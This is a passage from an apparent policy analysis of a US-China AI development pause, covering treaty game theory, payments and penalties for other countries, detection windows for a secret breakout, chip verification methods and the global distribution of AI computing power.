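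Most later work also finds that adding competitors makes a race more dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. A company gets the whole benefit of its own speed but considers only its share of the added danger, and that share shrinks as more companies join. Adding companies therefore makes each one race harder, provided the total danger at any given pace stays the same. If each new company adds its own danger, the others may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

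A partial agreement may also disappoint. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone. Gan also summarises a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, a larger share goes towards speed. These results concern companies, and governments may be more cautious.

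These models apply less to small countries than they seem to. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an added team is as likely as any other to be the most capable, which isn't true of a country well behind the leaders. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to 1. A third team therefore makes no difference until it challenges for second place.

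A pause could bring that about. Suppose e is 1, the United States and China act as one team with a capability of 3, and the best outsider has a capability of 2. With a lead of 1, the pair can be completely safe. If the outsider reaches 2.6 during a pause, the lead falls to 0.4, and the chance of disaster once the race resumes is 60 per cent. The two powers would do better to slow the outsider down as well, or to use the pause to make AI safer.

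### Giving lesser powers lighter duties

If a treaty requires the same restraint from everyone, the two powers may be tempted to weaken it. Under Harstad's payoffs, with b and c equal to 1 and danger assumed to be additive, each power restrains itself by 1 and gets 0.5 when only the two sign. Suppose that five lesser powers, each a tenth as large, would sign only if every member's required restraint were halved.

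| Treaty | Restraint by each large power | Restraint by each lesser power, relative to its size | Payoff to each large power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two powers only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Equal duties for all seven | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Lighter duties for lesser powers | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If all signatories must accept the same duties, the two powers prefer the broad treaty even though it halves their duties to each other. This is the shallow-treaty problem in a two-power world. The problem disappears if the lesser powers can sign on easier terms, as Gilligan's objection to identical duties implies.

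In Gilligan's own numerical example, including a reluctant state makes the treaty deeper. Five states pollute a shared body of water. Without a treaty, four would each emit 1 unit and the fifth, the reluctant one, would emit 2. If all five sign, the reluctant state cuts its emissions by a third, to 1.34, and total emissions fall from 6 to about 2.2. If only the four keener states sign, total emissions are about 3.5, and three of those four emit 0.33 each instead of the 0.11 they would emit under the broader treaty.

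But the reluctant state would do slightly better outside the treaty, with a payoff of −0.55 instead of −0.74. It signs only because Gilligan assumes that a single refusal blocks the treaty and restarts negotiations. The United States and China could make such a rule, but once a lesser power refused, they would be tempted to go ahead without that power.

If the danger depends on the most capable system anyone builds, the treaty can't ease terms for a lesser power by giving it a higher ceiling than the others, because that power could then build the system everyone else has agreed not to build. The treaty could still let it advance up to a common ceiling that binds the two leaders immediately. A country years away from the ceiling gives up little by accepting it today, so the two powers would benefit from recruiting others early.

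### Paying countries to join

In the three-country example, the outsider loses only 1 by joining, while its restraint is worth 3 to each of the other two. If each of them pays it 0.5, the outsider gets 6 and they get 4.5 each, compared with 2 each if it stays out.

With equal countries, though, each country wants to be the one that receives the payment. If one of the payers left, the other two would still cooperate, and the leaver would get 6 instead of 4.5. The treaty could prevent this only by giving each country 6, for a total of 18, but it produces only 15.

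Unequal size can solve this problem. Suppose the third country is a tenth as large as each of the other two, so that it loses 0.4 by holding back and each of them gains 0.3. Its own gains from anyone's restraint are also a tenth as large, so joining leaves it 0.37 worse off. The two large powers together gain 0.6, which is enough to pay it to join. Neither large power wants to become the outsider instead. If one left, the remaining large power would lose more by holding back than it and the small country would gain together, so the treaty would collapse and the power that left would get nothing. The payments can work because the treaty needs both large powers, which remains true with up to three small countries of this size. With four or more, the small countries could in principle pay one large power to hold back alone, which would tempt the other to leave.

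A 2001 result of Barrett's, which Harstad cites, supports the same conclusion: when countries are very unequal, a large coalition may be impossible without payments. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations* (Singer and Musacchio, 2010) gives a detailed example, in which 12 spacefaring nations, or groups of nations, decide how many of their old satellites to remove from orbit. Of the 4,096 possible coalitions, 1,280 are stable when members can pay one another. The stable coalition that removes the most satellites consists of the three largest launchers and the three smallest, and it achieves 46 per cent of what all 12 would achieve together.

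That is much better than most treaty models with equal countries, but more than half of the benefit is still missing. The three largest launchers account for about 64 per cent of launches, and several medium-sized ones stay outside the coalition. If AI is more concentrated than launches are, a few large members could cover more of the problem. But if the danger depends on the most capable system, a coalition without the medium-sized powers leaves out the countries most likely to catch up.

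Payments can also backfire. Harstad cites work by Hoel and Schneider in which payments raise emissions. A government that expects payment for stopping an AI programme has a reason to start one, or to make an existing one look more threatening. The two powers could reduce this risk by offering the same benefits to any country that accepts the rules, whether or not it has a frontier programme. The benefits could include access to existing AI systems, cheap computing power for permitted purposes or security guarantees.

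### Penalties for staying out

The other way to change the outsider's choice is to penalize staying out. In the three-country example, a penalty of more than 1 is enough, because the outsider then gets less than the 5 it would get by joining.

Withdrawing restraint is a poorly targeted penalty because it hurts everyone. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* calls this collective reciprocity and contrasts it with *club reciprocity*, in which members withhold a benefit only from the country that refuses or cheats. Collective reciprocity works best in small groups, while club reciprocity can support agreements that are both broad and deep. An AI treaty could use both. The United States and China would enforce restraint on each other by threatening to resume the race, and on other countries by withholding something valuable from them.

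The paper also compares the emissions of countries in climate treaties with a weighted average of similar countries outside them. It finds no detectable effect from the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement, which have no such targeted penalties. Under the Kigali Amendment, which extended the ozone treaty and its penalties to a group of powerful greenhouse gases, members' emissions of those gases fell sharply. That fits the argument, but the penalties may not be the only reason, because replacing one family of industrial chemicals is much easier than cutting emissions across a whole economy.

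Trade restrictions are the best-studied penalty. Barrett showed in 1997 that a credible threat of trade sanctions can sustain cooperation when a threat to stop protecting the environment can't. William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that countries form climate clubs, whose members would put tariffs on imports from non-members. But tariffs also hurt the countries that impose them, so the threat is credible only if members would rather carry it out than tolerate free riders. When there are few members, they may lose too much trade for the threat to be credible.

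Advanced chips are a more promising tool, because a country without them will struggle to reach the frontier. Withholding them would hurt an outsider and also reduce the danger it poses, so the two powers would have a good reason to carry out the threat. But Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so the two powers would need cooperation from some of the same places they hope to bring into the agreement. They also can't withhold chips that a country already owns or models that anyone can download. A country that expects a cut-off may also stockpile chips or start making its own.

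The United States and China could also disagree about whom to punish. Each might keep supplying its own allies or partners when the other wanted to cut them off. Outsiders could then play one power off against the other, as smaller states often did in the Cold War. The penalties are therefore strongest against countries that neither power wants to protect.

### Several treaties, or countries that look further ahead

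The two powers don't have to fit everyone into one treaty. Harstad points out that several coalitions of three could exist side by side. With ten equal countries, three such treaties would raise total restraint from 7 to 20 per cent of the first best. Asheim and colleagues (2006), cited by Harstad, find that two agreements can leave countries better off than a single global treaty.

Lesser AI powers might find a treaty of their own easier to accept. They could agree to stay below the frozen frontier and use inspectors from their own group, without giving American or Chinese officials access to their data centres. This would help most if the total danger is the sum of the danger from each country's systems, because each treaty would then reduce some of it. If the danger depends on the most capable system, the treaties protect everyone only as well as the weakest treaty does, and a country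 outside them all can still undo that protection.

A treaty might also hold more countries if they look further ahead. In Harstad's example, such farsighted countries can sustain treaties of 3, 5, 8, 13 or 20. They can't sustain a treaty of seven, the number needed to include two powers and five lesser ones. A member of that treaty gets 18, in units of c²/b. If it leaves, it can expect one more country to follow and the other five to stay, which gives it 20. A treaty of five still achieves 48 per cent of the first-best restraint for seven equal countries, compared with 14 per cent for a treaty of three.

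The stable coalition sizes depend on the model. *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries* (Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg, 2022) uses a model of the world economy and the climate in which countries are farsighted. When governments are very patient and exhaustible fossil fuel is the only source of energy, the stable sizes follow the Tribonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous three: 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24. All countries could then sign a single treaty if there were seven of them, but not if there were five.

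Vosooghi and colleagues also find that their results survive renegotiation and don't depend on whether countries have equal capital, productivity or fuel reserves. In their model, these differences enter each country's payoff separately from the gains from cooperation, so they don't affect the decision to join. Differences between AI powers probably would matter, because farsightedness deters a country from leaving only if its departure would make others leave. The United States and China might hardly react if a small country with no prospect of reaching the frontier withdrew, but they would react much more strongly to one that was about to overtake them.

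### A draft treaty with two powers at its centre

Scher and colleagues provide the full text of a possible agreement that puts the United States and China in charge and is meant to bind everyone else. The two are the only initial members of an Executive Council, which sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of a technical body that runs the agreement. New council decisions need consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The council can invite other parties to join its discussions, but they get no vote unless it admits them as full members.

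The limits are the same for every party. The draft prohibits new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than some leading open models had used by the time the draft appeared. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be present at the site. A company in France or India would therefore need permission from both powers to train even a medium-sized model. Parties must also move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. The draft restricts research as well, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the computation they are still allowed.

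The draft would put more pressure on countries that stay out than most environmental treaties do. Only parties could own or run chips and factories that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. Parties would control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties, and could use sanctions and visa bans. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, they could go further and disrupt the project. Countries that join could receive security benefits and access to computing power for permitted uses, but lesser powers would get no lighter limits on training.

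Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the two powers could attract nearly all other states and hold back any developer that refused, mainly because the United States and China have considerable influence. But they don't model whether either power would accept the harm to itself from using that influence against a valuable partner. Sanctions might persuade a small country that imports all its chips, but they would be a weaker threat against a nuclear-armed state with large data centres of its own. Using force against such a state could be as dangerous as the AI project it was meant to stop.

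The draft would let Taiwan accept the rules and inspections without formally becoming a party, as it already does under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. This would avoid a dispute over its status that could cause the agreement to fail, and would bring the most important chipmaker under supervision.

Other important countries may want a seat on the Executive Council in return for their cooperation. The draft allows this, but every new member would get a veto. If the council admitted five lesser powers, any one of seven governments could block a change to the limits, including one needed to keep up with better algorithms. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small for this reason. The two powers could probably secure some countries' cooperation more safely by offering computing power and security guarantees than by sharing control.

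## Whether a secret breakout can be caught in time

The United States and China will each suspect the other of secretly continuing the paused work, however many countries the pause covers. Barrett's Getting-Even strategy can work even when detection is slow, because a country that cheats later makes up its victim's loss. In the two-country example, a discount factor of 0.9 is enough to deter even a violation that stays hidden for ten rounds.

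But the victim can collect the penance only if it discovers the violation before the contest is decided. Suppose one power secretly resumed AI development during a pause (a *breakout*) and gained a lasting military advantage. Its rival would have nothing left to threaten it with. The *response window* is the time a country has to detect a breakout and act before it becomes decisive. Optimists about two powers tend to assume that the window is long enough for each to answer the other's violations, while pessimists doubt it. Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress allows only a limited delay, but it doesn't establish how much time the two powers would have or what they would lose by using it.

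### The price of catching a cheat

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models a leader and a follower six months behind. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which they share equally if both pause or both race. If only one races, it gets all 4. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither races, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

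| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A country breaks out and its rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country keeps waiting while its rival races | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and each get a payoff of 1.0. A treaty could add inspectors at both countries' expense. If one country breaks out, the inspectors detect it at a rate of m per month, so the probability that they catch it within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they catch it, the other country restarts its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6.

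A country that breaks out therefore gets 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time and 3.2 if they don't. Complying is at least as good if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw), or m ≥ 0.383/w,

where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5. This is the deterrence bound: the shorter the window, the more monitoring the countries need.

The participation bound limits the level of monitoring, m, that the two countries will accept. Each country gains 1.5 if both pause instead of racing, but monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, so they will sign only if m is at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Some level of monitoring satisfies both bounds only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

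Inspectors need only a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time to make complying the better choice. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies similar reasoning to the design of monitoring equipment: a state that wants its cheating to stay secret may refrain even if it has a fair chance of succeeding.

A government may not find this very reassuring, since a rival that broke out would succeed 68 per cent of the time. It could ask for only a little more monitoring. With a 12-month window, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for gives a 49 per cent chance of catching a breakout.

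The required chance of catching a breakout in time also depends heavily on how much an unanswered breakout is worth. If it were worth 10 instead of 3.2, inspectors would need an 83 per cent chance, and the critical window would be 32 months. A government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent dominance would therefore face a much harder problem than in the example. Gan acknowledges having no evidence for the values of survival and control.

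### Why the window shrinks during a pause

If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag. At first, about 81 per cent of its progress comes from diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. As it gets closer, it has less left to learn and has to rely on its own slower research. Gan treats a breakout as decisive once the follower catches up, so the response window starts at 12 months.

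However, both countries keep installing chips during the pause. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. The gap between the two countries' AI systems stays the same, but a follower that breaks out later has more computing power and catches up sooner.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Average time to a finding (months) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
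|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 15 | 0.70 |

(The average time to a finding can be longer than the window because inspectors need only a 32 per cent chance of being early enough.)

After two years, the window has shrunk by more than half. Inspectors could still deter a breakout, but each country would then get 0.70, less than the 1.0 it gets from racing. The agreement can hold only until month 18.9, because the window then falls below 6.89 months. A government that watched only the capability gap would see no change and might think it had as much time as on the first day.

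The game covers a single review date, when the countries choose whether to comply, and the contest then runs to its end, so the date doesn't predict how long a treaty would last. The countries can't renew the agreement, and one that cheats has no later agreements to lose. Adding renewal and later agreements to the model could make restraint easier, as it does in Barrett's repeated game. But the model also leaves out false alarms by inspectors, which could restart the race by mistake.

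Monitoring also doesn't remove the equilibrium in which both governments race. Even during the months when cooperation is possible, racing is still each government's best reply if it expects the other to race, so the two powers would need some reason to trust each other at the start.

### What brings the date forward or pushes it back

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month at which the agreement can hold |
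|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The victim needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The victim needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 45% of control in a race | 25.7 |
| The leader would win 55% | 10.8 |
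| The leader would win 60% | 2.9 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts almost to the end of the three-year pause in the example. After month 31.8, the leader is due to restart before a follower that broke out could draw level. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't afford to deter a breakout even on the first day. These costs cover only the resources used for monitoring. They leave out the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors might learn where a country is weak, so the full burden could be greater.

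Each month that a government needs to restart its programme shortens the agreement by about four months. A restart might involve confirming the finding, persuading political leaders and reassembling research teams. Keeping a programme ready to restart would save time, but the other side might see this as preparation for a breakout.

Matched safety research helps because it makes a pause more valuable. Gan supposes that both countries agree to match the leader's level of safety research and that inspectors check this too. If this lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent, the payoff from pausing rises from 2.5 to 2.6 and the critical window falls to 5.44 months. The countries would still benefit if the extra checks raised the cost of monitoring by up to 27 per cent. The size of the risk reduction comes from a simulation, and Gan applies it to an assumed starting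 risk, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much such a term might add.

Unequal stakes give the country with less to gain from an agreement more reason to cheat. If the leader would win 60 per cent of control in a race, the follower would expect a smaller share from pausing too, but could still win all of it by breaking out. The agreement is therefore worth less to the follower, and breaking out would gain it more. If American officials are right that the United States would win a race, China has more reason to cheat on an agreement that preserves the American lead.

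Greater danger can also undermine the agreement. The risks in the game are milder than those in Gan's simulation of AI development, where a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and a three-year pause that both countries keep has a 2.3 per cent chance. If the game used those figures, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would therefore not be credible, and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower.

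Safety research during the pause would slowly make a race more survivable, and the threat to race would become credible after 6.1 months. The agreement could hold only from then until month 10.4. When Gan lowers the risk from a race to 28 per cent, the threat is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts only a tenth of a month. Shared danger gives both powers more reason to pause, but too much of it can keep a threat to race from being credible.

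### Near-equal rivals have less time

Neither side in a balanced duopoly starts with an advantage to protect, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, a mutual pause is easier to sustain at exact parity than with a small gap. But each state in the model only chooses whether to race or pause, and the model doesn't account for how long it would take to notice a secret change of plan.

In Gan's model, countries that are more alike have less time to respond. The follower is six months behind in every row of the next table, but in each later row it does more of its own research and relies less on diffusion.

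| Follower's research capacity, relative to the leader's | Response window at the start (months) | Last month at which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.71, with no diffusion | 6.0 | Never holds |
| 1.00, with no diffusion | 4.4 | Never holds |

A follower slows down as it approaches the frozen frontier if it mainly learns from the leader, but not if it has strong research of its own. A follower with strong research also benefits more from the chips it installs during the pause. Deterring a follower with as much computing power as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At half the baseline cost of monitoring, an agreement between the two powers could at least begin.

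When two countries have equally capable systems, a country that breaks out takes the lead at once. The time its rival has to respond then depends on how large a lead would be decisive, meaning the rival could no longer recover. At the baseline cost, an agreement can never hold if a lead worth six months of full-speed progress is decisive. It can hold until month 5.7 if the decisive lead is nine months, until month 12.4 if it is 12 months, and until month 22.8 if it is 18 months.

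A large lead can therefore give the leader time to respond, at least while the follower has much less computing power. This makes the bargain over the American lead harder, because a common ceiling that let China close the gap might persuade it to sign but would also leave both countries less time to respond. Giving China chips in exchange for signing has the same drawback. Better protection of American research would help, since halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial window from 12 to 14.9 months. Equality does have one advantage, which is that two countries with equally long windows need the least time to respond when they also expect equal shares of control.

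### A five-year pause

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen are among the proposal's six authors, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls the proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and resume it in 2040.

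In Gan's simulation, a mutual one-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 per cent, and a two-year pause lowers it to 7 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing its AI can remove the danger from the other's. Without that assumption, the risk after a two-year pause is still 79 per cent.

The main example supports an agreement for less than a third of Plan A's five years. Its equations, extended to four years, give a response window of only about two months. Even if monitoring cost half as much, the window would become too short after about three years.

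But Plan A would remove much of what shrinks the window. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A cheat could then secretly use only the remaining 1.5 per cent, and that hidden stock wouldn't grow.

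The follower in Gan's main example is a fair stand-in for such a project, because its own research starts at about the level that 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would produce. If its computing power stays fixed, the same equations imply that it would take about 15 months to catch up, whether it breaks out on the first day or in the fourth year. That is more than twice the critical window, so the agreement could last as long as nothing else changed. But better algorithms would shorten the catch-up time, because they let a hidden project do more with the same chips.

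Either government could also break out openly, by expelling the inspectors and using every chip in its territory. Its rival would know at once, but would face all the computing power the country had built up during the agreement. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo suggests giving each side a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Another option is to build them in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them with less risk of starting a world war. Each government would have to trust its rival not to use the kill switch or attack the data centres while the agreement held.

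According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is much longer than 15 months because the hidden project has to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, while Gan's follower only has to catch up with systems that have stopped improving.

In Gan's simulation, even if the follower breaks out on the first day and overtakes the paused leader, the leader is still first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. It restarts on schedule after three years and gets there in month 39.6. The short window for catching a breakout therefore matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for instance because the follower could use its systems to attack. If only the final result counts, Plan A has far more time to catch a breakout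 than the main example implies.

Gan's model is not an independent check on Plan A, because several of its inputs come from the AI Futures Project, including the follower's six-month lag and the 12 months it needs to catch up. The two differ more on the burden of monitoring. In Gan's example, deterring a breakout uses up 57 per cent of each country's gain from the agreement on the first day. Kokotajlo thinks the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. If monitoring needed only this hardware, Gan's figure would probably be far too high, but equipment in declared data centres can't find undeclared ones.

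### What inspectors could check now

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: monitoring the chips in declared data centres, tracking newly made chips and finding hidden ones.

Inspectors could begin on declared data centres straight away. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This would show where the chips are, but not what they are doing. If a company were allowed to run existing models during a pause, inspectors would have to make sure it wasn't training a new one.

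Several methods could help with this:

- Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. Building such computers is difficult, because each side has to be sure that they won't leak its secrets.
- Operators could limit the flow of data between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little to train a large model efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.
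- A tamper-proof processor attached to each chip could check what the chip was doing and report only whether it complied. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.
- Devices on a data centre's cables could record a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes. An auditor could later ask to see the data behind any fingerprint.

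Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart review need years of research before anyone could use them. More recent work still describes much of the technology as unfinished. Astral Codex Ten puts Plan A's monitoring equipment one to two years away. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) says that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing.

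More intrusive inspections can often make up for missing technology. As a last resort, inspectors could have chips switched off and check that they stay off. A very deep pause is therefore easier to verify than a moderate one, because inspectors don't have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. But it would be much more expensive, since companies couldn't use those chips to serve customers.

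Tracking new chips is relatively manageable because few factories can make advanced ones. Export controls already give governments a reason to develop tracking methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspections of data centres as relatively well established. It also proposes a newer method that would require buyers to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. Both could later support an international agreement, though they can detect violations but not stop them.

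Hidden chips are the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one above this size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if a government deliberately hides it.

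Researchers have traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. That is roughly 5 per cent of the total, while Plan A's designers expect to miss 1.5 per cent. Even 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips, which a government could spread over some 30 sites near the limit of reliable satellite detection. Scher and Thiergart warn that several smaller data centres may be able to train a large model together, so they trust tracking chips more than searching for buildings.

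Either power could also break out through secret research on better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research, including ways to find covert projects, but ranks them only by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. Monitoring AI in weapons and other mobile devices would be even harder, and Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects it to face severe political obstacles. The two powers might therefore be able to verify a limit on large training runs well before a limit on military AI.

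Scher and colleagues think their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They add that advances in AI could weaken it, and that the political will to adopt it doesn't yet exist. The two governments agreed to far more modest steps in September. Besides the AI dialogue and incident channel, they promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

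### The detection times that would settle the question

Most of this work rates methods by their cost, their readiness or the size of the site they could find. To use Gan's model, governments would also need to know how quickly inspectors would find a violation. In the model's main example, an average detection time of 31 months is short enough at the start of a pause, but it has to fall to 15 months after two years and about five months after four.

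The two powers could measure how long detection takes by staging violations. One team could remove chips from a declared data centre, and another could start a forbidden training run there, both without warning the inspectors. The hardest test would be to set up a hidden site with a known number of chips and see how long the other country's inspectors and intelligence agencies took to find it. Each government could first run these exercises in its own territory without revealing anything to its rival.

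An average could be misleading, however. Gan assumes that a hidden project is equally likely to be discovered in any month, but inspectors may have their best chance while workers are building the site and moving chips into it, and almost none afterwards. Governments would therefore need to know what share of hidden sites inspectors find within the response window. With Gan's payoffs, finding one site in three would be enough, even if the others stayed hidden forever. One in three would be far too few if a successful breakout were worth much more.

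The exercises should time governments as well as inspectors. A suspicious satellite image has no effect until officials agree on what it shows and are ready to act. In Gan's example, a two-month delay shortens the agreement by eight months.

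## How concentrated frontier AI is, and how soon others could catch up

Inspectors might catch the United States or China secretly breaking a pause, but a country outside their pact could keep developing AI openly. Whether that country could undermine the pause depends on how far behind it starts and how much computing power it can use.

### Two unequal leaders

The research organisation Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) reports that the remaining 18 per cent went to everyone else. The American share is still rising and reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the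 Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 per cent of the chips, but many of them are weaker models.

*AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (The Economist, May 2026) says that the United States and China house 90 per cent of the world's frontier computing power. The article gives no source, but the number probably comes from older data on large clusters of AI chips. As of May 2025, Epoch AI put about three-quarters of these clusters' performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China, for a total of about 90 per cent.

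The newer shares add up to only 82 per cent, but the newer data also cover chips outside large clusters, so the lower total doesn't mean the United States and China are losing ground. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures in the cluster data are lower bounds, because they include only verified systems.

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. China has three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres built or under construction, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It also expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

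So the duopoly could end with China dropping out rather than a third country joining. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, however, assumes that China's share will grow to about 15 per cent by 2031, with 5 per cent for Europe and 11 per cent for the rest of the world outside the United States.

### How many months behind

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models vary a lot. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes a 2026 Stanford study in which China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". In April of that year, Kyle Chan testified to Congress that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months. Gan's assumption of six months is in the middle of this range.

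All of these gaps are shorter than the difference in computing power alone would suggest. The United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, China now has what the United States had about 17 months ago. China would be that far behind if it had to discover everything for itself and spent the same share of its computing power on research as the United States.

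Chinese companies do better than this partly because they learn from American ones and partly because they have found more efficient methods of their own. Chan describes a DeepSeek technique that reduces the computation and memory a model needs, and notes that other Chinese developers have adopted it. If a country with a seventh of the leader's computing power can stay within nine months of the leader, other countries might get closer to the frontier than their share of the world's chips implies.

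Other countries have not yet caught up with the United States and China. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) count a country as having a frontier developer only if a company based there has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. None of their twenty jurisdictions had one on 30 July 2026. They treat France and Canada as borderline because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models, though below the threshold. In the commentator Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data, the United States and China likewise account for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models.

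Countries other than the United States and China look a little stronger by number of models, though a notable model can be far smaller than a frontier one. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) counts 104 notable language models from the United States in 2025, 62 from China, 9 from South Korea and 6 from Europe.

The California threshold is also a hundred times higher than the limit on training runs in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. A company well short of the frontier could still have to stop training under that treaty, so more countries would have something to give up than the few with frontier developers.

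### Countries that could come third

A country can have AI chips on its territory without being able to train a frontier model. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between the country where a company is headquartered and the country where it operates. Swiss companies are active in nine parts of the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are active in one part, while four parts have activity in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither headquarters nor local operations are enough to give a government control.

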